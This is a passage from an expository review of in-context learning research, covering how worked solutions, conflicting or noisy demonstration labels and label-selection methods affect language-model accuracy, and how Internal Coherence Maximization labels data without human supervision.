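p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the question, z the chain of thought, y the final answer and D the demonstrations. A simple fix is to delete the demonstrations once the model has finished reasoning, which replaces the last factor with p(y | x, z). This did better than leaving one demonstration in place but still worse than the zero-shot prompt, so much of the harm from demonstrations seems to occur during the reasoning.

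Their main method, Insight-to-Solve, also hides the worked solution while the model solves the new problem. The model first compares the demonstrated question with the new one. It then uses this comparison and the worked solution to write an analysis of which techniques carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem guided only by that analysis. An extended version lets the model revise its reasoning.

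The extended version raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output by 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA, compared with zero-shot prompting. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME with the basic version. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, less than the value of one problem in the 30-problem competition. The method makes the model generate more text, which could help by itself, but it also beat other ways of using extra computation. If the gains are real, they come from turning a demonstration into written advice.

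According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. This advice makes sense for worked solutions to mathematical problems, but not for every demonstration. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same R1 model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no demonstrations to 91.3% with thirty. The boundary between neighbouring levels is partly a convention, which a model can learn from labelled examples but can hardly work out by reasoning.

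### Up to 128 worked solutions

In May 2026, Chung and colleagues published a study of much longer prompts. They compared four ordinary post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B) with four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1). They tested reasoning with GSM8K, competition mathematics from the MATH set, and questions about detective novels, and included several classification tasks for comparison. They used at most 128 demonstrations per prompt because one geometry solution can be about thirty times as long as a labelled banking query.

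The ordinary models improved steadily on classification with more demonstrations, but their scores on reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell, even for the 70-billion-weight Llama. The reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better in mathematics with more worked solutions. This does not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's report, because the study's tables begin at 16 demonstrations and have no zero-shot scores. A model could lose accuracy with the first few solutions and regain it with later ones.

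The improvement was also less regular than the paper suggests. Qwen3-14B's gain on geometry came entirely between 64 and 128 demonstrations. On the detective questions, its score fell from 76.0% with 16 demonstrations to 72.7% with 128. GPT-5.2, which the researchers added for one experiment, improved from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective questions but stayed at about 76% on geometry.

### Whose solutions work best?

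Chung and colleagues then replaced the datasets' solutions with ones the tested model had written. Prompts for the two Qwen3 models contained the model's first attempt at each problem, right or wrong. Prompts for the other two models contained only attempts that had ended in a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy over five random orderings.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Dataset solutions | Model's own solutions |
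|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| | 128 | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| | 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% (wrong) |
| | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% (wrong) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% (wrong) |
| | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% (wrong) |

A model's own wrong solutions worked better than correct ones from the dataset. Chung and colleagues argue that demonstrations help only if the model can understand them, and that a model most easily follows text like its own. This is plausible, but they infer ease of understanding from who wrote the solution and do not measure it. Familiar wording and layout might produce the same result. The wrong solutions may also come from harder problems, since a model makes no errors on problems it always solves.

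The explanation also implies that stronger models should depend less on their own solutions, and the paper says that they do. In the table, however, Qwen3-14B gains more from its own solutions than Qwen3-8B does. Qwen3-8B also scored higher with Qwen3-14B's solutions than with its own when given 16 demonstrations (86.3% against 83.6%), though it scored lower when given 128 (81.2% against 88.5%).

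### The order of worked solutions

Bertsch and colleagues had found that order matters less in long prompts for classification. For reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues report that order matters more as the prompt grows. They suspected that abrupt changes of topic or method were responsible, so they used a separate model to turn each demonstration into a vector e, with similar texts close together. The angle at demonstration i measures how sharply the sequence changes direction:

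θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)]

Three vectors at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a line, so the angle is 0°. If the third is at (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°. Orderings with smaller total angles tended to give higher accuracy (correlation about −0.55).

The researchers then arranged demonstrations to keep the angles small. This improved on the original order in 18 of 24 comparisons, by at most 5.4 points. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from grouping similar problems, they also tested an order that kept similar problems together but made the angles large. With 16 geometry solutions, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with small angles and 72.7% with large ones. With 128, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so the order made little difference in the longest prompt.

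Sensitivity to order did not always grow with the number of demonstrations. In a repeat of the test with new demonstrations, the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B in number theory was below 1 point with both 16 and 128 dataset solutions. Llama 3.1 8B was far more sensitive, with a standard deviation of 3.6 to 8.1 points on geometry. Using the model's own solutions instead of the dataset's reduced this to between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

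### A method or an answer format?

The most direct way to test whether a model takes a method from worked solutions is to replace the reasoning in each one while keeping the question and final answer. Chung and colleagues did this with geometry problems, using the first problem's reasoning for all of them. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B.

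They take this as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the prompt. The drops are in the right direction but small, amounting to about 12 and 6 of the 479 geometry test problems in MATH. Even with mismatched reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 demonstrations, compared with 9.4 with the proper solutions. Most of its gain must therefore come from something else, such as the questions, the answers or the general form of the solutions.

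A theoretical paper helps to explain when a method could carry over. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat a worked solution as a division of the task into K smaller tasks, and prove an upper limit on the model's error of roughly this form:

error ≤ Σₖ C · exp(Lₖ²) · Eₖ

Eₖ is the model's largest error on training prompts at step k, C is a constant, and Lₖ measures how sharply the error can change when the prompt changes. Lₖ is large if the demonstrations don't make clear what the step should do. Raising Lₖ from 1 to 2 multiplies its term in the bound by e³, or about 20. A worked solution is therefore most useful when it divides an unfamiliar task into familiar steps and makes each step clear. The result limits how large the error can be, but does not prove that adding a solution reduces it.

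This fits the experiments with older models. Text-davinci-002 could already add and subtract, and even invalid solutions prompted it to do so one step at a time. Worked solutions are still a reasonable way to bring out such abilities in small or older models on problems with several steps. For strong post-trained models, a clear instruction usually does as well on school and competition mathematics, and a few solutions may make a reasoning model worse. Worked solutions are more likely to help when a task has a step or an answer format that is hard to describe. Long prompts of worked solutions may also teach Qwen3 models some method, but it is unclear whether they work better than no demonstrations.

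## What happens when demonstrations disagree with one another?

If every label in a prompt is flipped, the demonstrations are all wrong but still agree with one another. If only one of eight labels is wrong, the set is mostly accurate, but that example conflicts with the others. To test whether agreement itself helps a model, researchers have to separate it from accuracy and specify which kind of agreement they mean.

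### Four kinds of consistency

| Kind of consistency | Two demonstrations that have it | Two that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| All labels follow one rule | a pale imitation → positive; with purpose and finesse → negative | a pale imitation → negative; falls flat as a spoof → positive |
| No two labels contradict each other | film A is better than film B → True; film B is better than film A → False | film A is better than film B → True; film B is better than film A → True |
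| Each label is predictable from the rest | a pale imitation → negative; a feeble imitation → negative | a pale imitation → negative; a feeble imitation → positive |
| All examples share a format | Review: a pale imitation. Label: negative / Review: falls flat as a spoof. Label: negative | Review: a pale imitation. Label: negative / "falls flat as a spoof" = BAD |

A set of demonstrations can have one of these properties without the others. Labels that depend on whether a word has an odd or even number of letters follow one rule, but the models in Gao and Gao's tests never learned it, so they could not have predicted one label from the rest. If every review is labelled "positive", the labels are easy to predict and don't contradict each other, but a model learns nothing about sentiment from them. When labels do contradict each other, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing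 anything about the films.

Predictability is a matter of degree. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, measure it as surprise, the negative log-probability that the model gives to a label after processing the earlier demonstrations:

surprise = −ln p(label | input, earlier demonstrations)

A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. Tan and colleagues added single examples to a fixed prompt in four two-way classification tasks. The more surprising the new label was, the further it shifted the model's general preference towards that label. A single unexpected example might therefore have more influence than its share of the prompt suggests. But a surprising label can be correct, such as a negative label on a review that praises a film sarcastically.

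### One wrong example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested how much damage one conflicting example does. In one of their tasks, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three of the sums show addition and one, on the third line, shows subtraction, so the majority answer is 9. In the other task, the model learns invented words for colours. Three examples might translate "zandolex" as purple and a fourth as blue. Without demonstrations, the models scored 32 to 42% on the operators, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and at most 8% on the invented words.

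Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two post-trained Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Given four to eight correct examples, Qwen3-4B answered 99 to 100% of the questions in both tasks correctly. Making one example wrong lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across all models and settings, and by as much as 58 points in the operator task. Accuracy still fell substantially when only one of eight examples was wrong. The prompts told the models to think step by step, but this did not prevent the losses.

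When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one in the operator task, the models usually used that example's operator rather than making an unrelated mistake. Qwen3-4B did so 81% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 71% of the time. Having one fewer correct example is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, since Qwen3-4B scored almost the same with four correct examples as with eight.

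A learner that weighed the examples equally would hardly react to a single conflicting one. Suppose the three operators are equally likely at first, and each example has an 80% chance of following the right one and a 10% chance of following each of the others. Three additions and one subtraction then favour addition over subtraction by 64 to 1, and seven additions and one subtraction favour it by about 262,000 to 1. In the earlier example of reversed film-review labels, one opposing label had a large effect because the reversed rule was so improbable to begin with, but the models had no comparable reason to doubt addition.

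Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operators in the network's early and middle layers, but a preference for one of them appeared only in the late layers. They converted the residual stream near the end of the network into word probabilities. With four correct examples, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one 0.00. When one of the four examples was wrong, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22, so the wrong operator had more than a third of the two operators' combined probability, though only a quarter of the examples supported it.

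They also identified attention heads that contribute to the error. Some, mostly in the earlier layers, attend strongly to particular positions and change their output sharply when the example there is wrong. Others, in the late layers, reduce their support for the correct operator. Removing up to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong example, while removing random heads lowered it. But the gains were small. The largest was a relative improvement of 11%, in Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%.

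### Accuracy by share of wrong labels

Models tolerate errors much better in a familiar task.

| Source and task | Wrong labels | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues, film reviews | about 10% | little change |
| The same | about 30% | starts to fall |
| Yoo and colleagues, 17 classification datasets | each additional 10% | about 3 points lower |
| Jiao and colleagues, operators and invented words | 12.5 to 25% | 16 points lower on average, at most 58 |

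Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMa-2-70B with 20% and 60% of the demonstration labels replaced by random ones, about half of which were wrong. Even at 20%, the model assigned a clearly lower probability to the correct answer, so it became less certain before it made more mistakes.

If the slope that Yoo and colleagues found applied to the operators and invented words, one wrong example in four to eight would lower performance by 4 to 8 points, well below the average drop that Jiao and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a larger drop makes sense, since a model can learn what "zandolex" means only from the other examples. Errors are also hard to avoid when people label data. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang and Song (2024) adapted ideas from training classifiers on noisy labels to this problem, and report that their method limits the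 drop in performance.

None of the experiments in the table held accuracy fixed. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one usually makes a set both less accurate and less consistent. With two possible labels, further errors make the set more consistent only when more than half of the labels are already wrong, because the set then gets closer to a complete reversal. Separating the effects of accuracy and consistency requires sets with the same number of errors but different consistency, such as labels from Internal Coherence Maximization and equally accurate noisy labels.

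### Where the wrong example stands

The loss Jiao and colleagues measured also depended on the position of the wrong example, although each example carried equal evidence. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer evidence about which positions matter most. They studied simple tasks such as naming the next letter or changing a letter to upper case, mostly with 15 demonstrations and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. For each pair of tasks, they divided the average spread of the residual-stream vectors within a task by the squared distance between the two tasks' average vectors. A low ratio means the network separates the tasks clearly.

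Wrong demonstrations raised this ratio and lowered performance, though the tasks remained distinguishable at moderate error rates. Errors late in the prompt blurred the representation more than early errors, which later correct examples could partly suppress. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that predictions lean towards whichever rule came last. But Tan and colleagues observed predictions shifting away from recently seen labels, so putting the most reliable examples last may not help every model.

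### Choosing examples with matching labels

A prompt can contain only correct labels and still favour the wrong answer. Suppose a new review is favourable, and the prompt holds two favourable reviews and six unfavourable ones. In *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025) define label consistency as the share of demonstrations that have the label the new input should get, which is 25% here. This differs from all four kinds of consistency in the table, since all eight labels may follow one rule.

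Their argument comes from label propagation, a method that passes labels from known examples to similar unlabelled ones. It assumes that similar inputs tend to have the same label. Chen and colleagues treat the concept behind the new input as a weighted sum of the concepts behind the demonstrations, plus an error. They then assume that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the label, which gives roughly

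|y − Σ sᵢyᵢ| ≤ L‖ε‖ + a term that depends on how dissimilar the inputs are

Here y is the correct label as a number, yᵢ are the demonstrated labels, sᵢ are their weights, ε is the error and L limits how fast labels can change. If favourable is 1, unfavourable is 0, the correct label is favourable and all eight weights are equal, the gap on the left is 0.75 with two favourable demonstrations and 0.25 with six. When the inputs are similar, a large gap implies a large error, so the best demonstrations resemble the new input and share its label. Chen and colleagues base the inequality on assumptions about smoothness, which they do not derive from how language models work.

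The correct label of the new input is unknown, so their method, TopK-SD, has to favour matching labels indirectly. Ordinary TopK selection turns every text into a vector and picks the K candidates closest to the new input. TopK-SD first moves each candidate's vector towards the average for its class:

new vector = λ × original vector + (1 − λ) × class average

The method moves the new input towards the midpoint of all the class averages, which favours no class. In a one-dimensional example, the negative class average is −1, the positive one is 1, and the new input is at 0.4. A negative example at 0.5 is closer to it than a positive example at 0. With λ = 0.5, each example moves halfway to its own class average, and the new input moves halfway to the midpoint at 0. This puts the negative example at −0.25, the positive one at 0.5 and the new input at 0.2, so the positive example is now closer.

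Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets with eight demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Random choice | TopK | TopK-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 61.4% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 67.7% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

Choosing examples by similarity raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points over random choice, and TopK-SD added another 0.3 to 1.5. The gain for Llama 3 is somewhat inflated because it reflects the best of ten values of λ on each dataset, while λ was fixed at 0.7 for the other models. On DeepSeek, TopK-SD lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets that test whether one text implies or answers another.

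Both methods used the datasets' own labels, so label accuracy was in one sense fixed. But TopK-SD also changed which inputs appeared and how often each label occurred, so part of the improvement could come from label frequencies, as in Yoo and colleagues' tests. To check, Chen and colleagues took a vote among the demonstrations' labels, without using a language model. On a question-classification dataset, moving from ordinary TopK to λ = 0.6 raised the vote's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6%, but Llama 3's only from 91.0% to 92.6%. Llama 3 clearly did more than count labels, but its small gain could still have come from the change in label frequencies.

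### When demonstrations conflict with instructions

A prompt can tell the model to subtract two numbers but give examples that add them. De Wynter found that a nonsensical instruction mattered less as the number of demonstrations grew, and Tong and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised learner.

They assume that every prompt comes from one task in a finite list, that each task has some prior probability, and that the task fixes the output for every input. They also assume that the demonstrations are independent, that demonstrations from any two tasks differ statistically, and that a small change in an instruction can have only a limited effect on how well it fits a task. The model must also predict as a Bayesian learner would, apart from some approximation error, which is a strong requirement given Falck and colleagues' results.

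The reasoning resembles de Wynter's, with the instruction as one piece of evidence among many. Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1, and each demonstration favours the right one by 4 to 1 on average. After five demonstrations, the odds are about even. After ten, the right task leads by about 1,000 to 1. In general, the prediction differs from the one the right task would give by at most

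β × exp(−αN)

where N is the number of demonstrations and α and β are positive constants. The instruction's influence therefore fades exponentially, although the approximation error of a real model does not shrink with N.

The result also holds when the same wrong instruction is repeated with every demonstration, and when a correct instruction is worded in several ways, such as "4 + 5" and "sum(4, 5)". It does not hold when each demonstration has a different wrong instruction, as in "1 − 2 → 3" followed by "product(4, 5) → 9", because each new instruction adds evidence for some wrong task. The upper limit on the error then includes a constant that does not shrink as N grows. Tong and colleagues call this a failure of convergence, but the error itself could still fall to zero while the upper limit stays above it.

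In one study, researchers tested Qwen3-235B on three-digit addition with 1 to 50 demonstrations and measured how strongly its output depended on the operator signs. With the correct plus sign, the dependence stayed near zero. When every sign was "×" but the answers were still sums, the dependence started high and gradually fell as demonstrations were added. When the signs varied among "×", "/" and "−", it rose. The last two conditions both used wrong signs and right answers, but differed in whether the signs agreed with one another. This is a rare comparison of consistent and inconsistent demonstrations with accuracy held fixed, though greater sensitivity to the signs does not necessarily mean more wrong answers.

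The theorem does not apply to the single wrong sum in Jiao and colleagues' prompts, because one wrong sum completely rules out addition if addition always produces the right output. Tong and colleagues show that correct examples can agree with one another and still not identify the rule. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both capitals and largest cities, while "Australia → Sydney" fits only largest cities. On a task that matched countries with sports, Qwen-30B was 16.4% accurate with eight ambiguous examples and 55.9% accurate with eight that clearly identified the rule.

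### Using one format throughout

Even when the demonstrations and the question share a template, a model's score can depend on which template is used. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave base models four demonstrations in the same template as the question, then changed the template while keeping the examples fixed. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.769 with the best template for each task and 0.469 with the worst. Because the demonstrations and the question always matched, the experiment does not measure the effect of mixing templates.

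The researchers compared mixed and uniform formats in fine-tuning. Mixed batches, which contained every template for an example, produced conflicting updates for 57 to 64% of the trained weights, but the final scores differed little. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.534 after training on one template per batch and 0.524 after training on mixed batches. The two models with 8 billion weights scored 0.002 and 0.003 higher with mixed batches, so even in fine-tuning a uniform format had no general advantage.

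## Can a model write its own consistent set of demonstrations?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) can help separate the effect of agreement between labels from the effect of their accuracy, because it searches for labels that support one another without checking whether they are correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced it for tasks on which people give unreliable labels. The experimenter provides unlabelled examples, a short task description and a rule for spotting contradictions, and a base model provides all the labels.

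The model writes the answers in the finished set, whether the set goes into a prompt or into fine-tuning. If those answers raise the model's score, the gain must come from abilities the weights already support, helped by the unlabelled examples and the rule. ICM is therefore a fairly direct test of elicitation.

In *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) had already tried the related idea of predicting the answers to all of a task's inputs jointly instead of one at a time. They report a 39-point gain over zero-shot prompting on GSM8K's word problems.

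### What the score rewards

ICM rates a set of labels in two ways. For mutual predictability, it takes one label away, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt as demonstrations, and records how probable the model finds the missing label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all of D except example i)

D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label. The sum would reach its maximum, 0, if the model were certain of every label. Apart from its sign, it resembles the surprise that Tan and colleagues measured, but here the model predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

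The second part counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematical problem can't both be right, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The combined score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 if the search is slow, without consulting any correct labels.

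One of the paper's illustrations is about honesty and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The four statements below are on the same theme, but their wording and all the probabilities are invented.

1. Reporting a failed unit test is more honest than hiding it.
2. Hiding a failed unit test is more honest than reporting it.
3. Fixing the code is more honest than deleting the unit test it fails.
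4. Deleting the unit test is more honest than fixing the code it checks.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Invented probability of each label, given the other three | P | I | U (α = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.85 | −0.54 | 0 | −26.8 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.50, 0.50, 0.30, 0.30 | −3.79 | 0 | −189.7 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 | −2.41 | 0 | −120.4 |
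| True, True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the first row are all honest, so the model can predict each one from the rest. The labels in the second row are honest for one pair of statements and reversed for the other. This breaks no logical rule, so only mutual predictability reveals the problem. The labels in the third row are all wrong but agree with one another. They still score worse than the first row because the ordinary meanings of "True" and "False" also influence the predictions, an effect Gao and Gao measured in their circuit.

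The last row has the best predictability but is useless. A model whose prompt contains only the label "True" predicts another "True", whatever the next statement is. With two thousand such demonstrations, each probability would be close to 1 and P close to 0. A correct set is very unlikely to match that, because it mixes two labels and includes some difficult examples. If ICM used mutual predictability alone, giving every example the same label would therefore score best.

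The penalty doesn't solve this by itself. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a pair lowers the score by 2 points, which at α = 50 is the same as losing only 0.04 nats of predictability. In the table, the uniform labels still have the highest score. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising U left many contradictions in the labels, so they made the search repair them as it goes.

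### How the search works

Two thousand True-or-False examples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM therefore uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The search begins by giving random labels to eight examples and repairing any contradictions among them. It then draws another example, usually an unlabelled one that a logical rule connects to examples already in the set. The model labels it with whichever answer is more probable given the current set. The search can also draw an example that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.

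If the new label contradicts an old one, the search tries the consistent ways of labelling the two and picks the one with the highest score. Wen and colleagues give the example of a set that contains "5 + 5 = 8 is True" and "3 + 4 = 7 is True". When the model adds "5 + 5 = 10 is True", the search can either relabel the new sum as False, which scores −8.3, or relabel "5 + 5 = 8" as False, which scores −0.3. The second score is higher, so the search corrects the old mistake. As published, the procedure adopts a repair only if it raises the total score, so it reduces contradictions but may not remove them all.

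Finally, the search compares the new score with the old one. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount Δ (a negative number), it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature at step n:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n))

Each new example adds a log probability, which is at most zero, so the score tends to fall as the set grows unless the new label makes the others easier to predict. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. With α = 50, Δ is 50 × ln 0.9, or about −5.3. The search accepts the label 59% of the time at the first step, when T is 10, but only 5% of the time at step 100, when T is about 1.8. With α = 20, the search would accept the label 31% of the time at step 100. This is why Wen and colleagues lower α when the search rejects too many labels.

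With no starting labels, the model has too little context to infer the task and performs close to chance. When the researchers started with a label for every example, either random or from zero-shot predictions, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. Eight random labels were usually enough to start the search, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations with random labels still convey the task and the format.

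In tests on 128 examples, the search needed an average of 2.0 to 3.9 steps per example. But each score requires a separate prediction for every label in the set, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. All the labelled examples must also fit in the context window.

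### Fine-tuning on the labels

Wen and colleagues turned three benchmarks into True-or-False tasks and labelled about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each. The last two columns of the table give accuracy after fine-tuning a base model on the labels. The zero-shot figures are approximate.

| Task | Base model | Zero-shot | ICM labels | Labels for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
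| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a written solution is correct instead of producing one. A score of 77.0% therefore can't be compared with the scores for solving GSM8K problems, especially since guessing would be right about half the time. In TruthfulQA, the model judges possible answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless.

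The comparisons with golden labels are the most informative about accuracy and agreement. ICM's labels contained errors but worked almost as well as golden labels, which were all correct. Perhaps the base models could not use the extra accuracy. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-weight Llama and about as well with the 70-billion-weight one, so the smaller model had more to gain from outside labels.

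On Alpaca, ICM is compared with noisy human labels, because only one person judged each training example, while a majority vote of four people determined the correct test answers. ICM's 2.5-point advantage amounts to about 23 of the 933 test items. Wen and colleagues call the advantage substantial, which seems to overstate it.

They also compared ICM with contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for a model's beliefs in its internal activity by requiring logical consistency. Even with the best layer chosen for each task, contrast-consistent search scored only 67.0% on GSM8K verification, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca. This suggests that logical consistency alone is not enough, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test.

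Wen and colleagues doubted their own results at first. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated the findings on another base model with separately written code. In TruthfulQA, information about the labels still leaked through the consistency rule. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule groups the answers to a question by whether their correct labels match, so a model that is sure of one answer can get the others right without judging them. The same researchers could not reproduce ICM's labelling results on Alpaca and found that simpler methods recover most of the gain. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make such methods look better than they would on many real tasks.

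### Guessing an author's gender from a prompt

The clearest prompting result comes from a task in which the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judges which is more likely to be the man's. The model was about 80% accurate with demonstrations labelled by ICM, the same as with golden labels. Five human annotators reached only an estimated 60%. That estimate is based on 100 test pairs, so its standard error is about 5 points, too small to explain the gap between the annotators and the model.

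The annotators also labelled 48 pairs for use as demonstrations. These labels never contradicted one another, but only 53.8% were correct, and they worked much less well in a prompt than ICM's labels. Labels can therefore be logically consistent and still be nearly random. To be useful, they also have to follow something the model can recognise in the posts.

### Coherent labels against equally accurate ones

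Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM succeeds simply because models tolerate errors in their demonstrations, in which case any mostly correct set might do as well as a perfect one. They took the correct labels and changed some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as many-shot demonstrations for Llama base models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

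This is good evidence that the number of errors does not determine how useful a set is. But the two sets differ in which examples they get wrong as well as in coherence, so the comparison does not show that coherence itself helps. Random changes affect easy examples as often as hard ones, while ICM will rarely label "5 + 5 = 10" as False. Most of ICM's mistakes are probably on examples that are hard for the model.

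A wrong label can mislead a model far more on an easy example than on a hard one. Suppose a model is inferring whether the labels follow the intended rule or are random. Under the intended rule, the correct label has a probability of 0.99 on an easy example and 0.6 on a hard one. If the labels are random, every label has a probability of 0.5. A wrong label then divides the odds of the intended rule by 50 (0.5/0.01) on the easy example, but by only 1.25 (0.5/0.4) on the hard one. It would take more than 17 errors on hard examples to lower the odds as much as one error on an easy example.

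The two explanations overlap, since a set is more mutually predictable when its errors fall where the model would make them. Wen and colleagues similarly suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of what is correct. But if where the errors fall explains the whole difference, ICM's labels may simply be harmless because they repeat what the model would have said anyway, and their agreement with one another would add nothing.

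A better control would change labels only on examples about as difficult as those ICM gets wrong. On paired data, it would also have to avoid the contradictions created by changing only one label in a pair. If ICM's labels still worked better than the control's labels, the case for coherence would be much stronger.

### Removing the rule and starting badly

The effect of removing the logical rule depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, ICM did only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to their results and that the rule mainly prevents such collapses, but the method still needs the rule to work on Alpaca.

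In another test on TruthfulQA, they started the search with golden, random or entirely wrong labels, then used the final labels as demonstrations for the 8-billion-weight Llama. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong starting labels lowered accuracy moderately.

This robustness is a little surprising, because a few reversed labels could lead the model to reverse all the others. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the search's ability to revise early labels. The meanings of "True" and "False" probably help too, because with labels such as "foo" and "bar", the search could not distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every label reversed.

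### A preference the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM ought to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". That poem always counts as better, but the task description only asks which poem is better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

The failure is a useful control, because leaked correct labels would probably have raised the score above chance. It also shows a limit of coherence. Labels based on the word "sun" are consistent, but so are labels based on rhyme or length. Nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that "sun" is the right criterion, so the search settles on whatever the model associates with a good poem. Wen and colleagues say the concept must be salient to the model. Demonstrations labelled by the person who likes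 the sun could supply what is missing, as in the case of the private messages whose authors a model learned to identify.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why coherent labels are sometimes accurate. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first label times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that when a learner has some correct labels and uses a prior to choose how to label the rest, the prior that best approximates the process behind the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. In practice, the best available approximation is a pretrained model. Coherence should therefore help with tasks that resemble the model's training text and fail at predicting one person's private taste in poems.

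The theorem doesn't quite cover ICM. It assumes at least some correct labels, and the researchers have only a conjecture for the case with none. It also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which Falck and colleagues' tests call into question.

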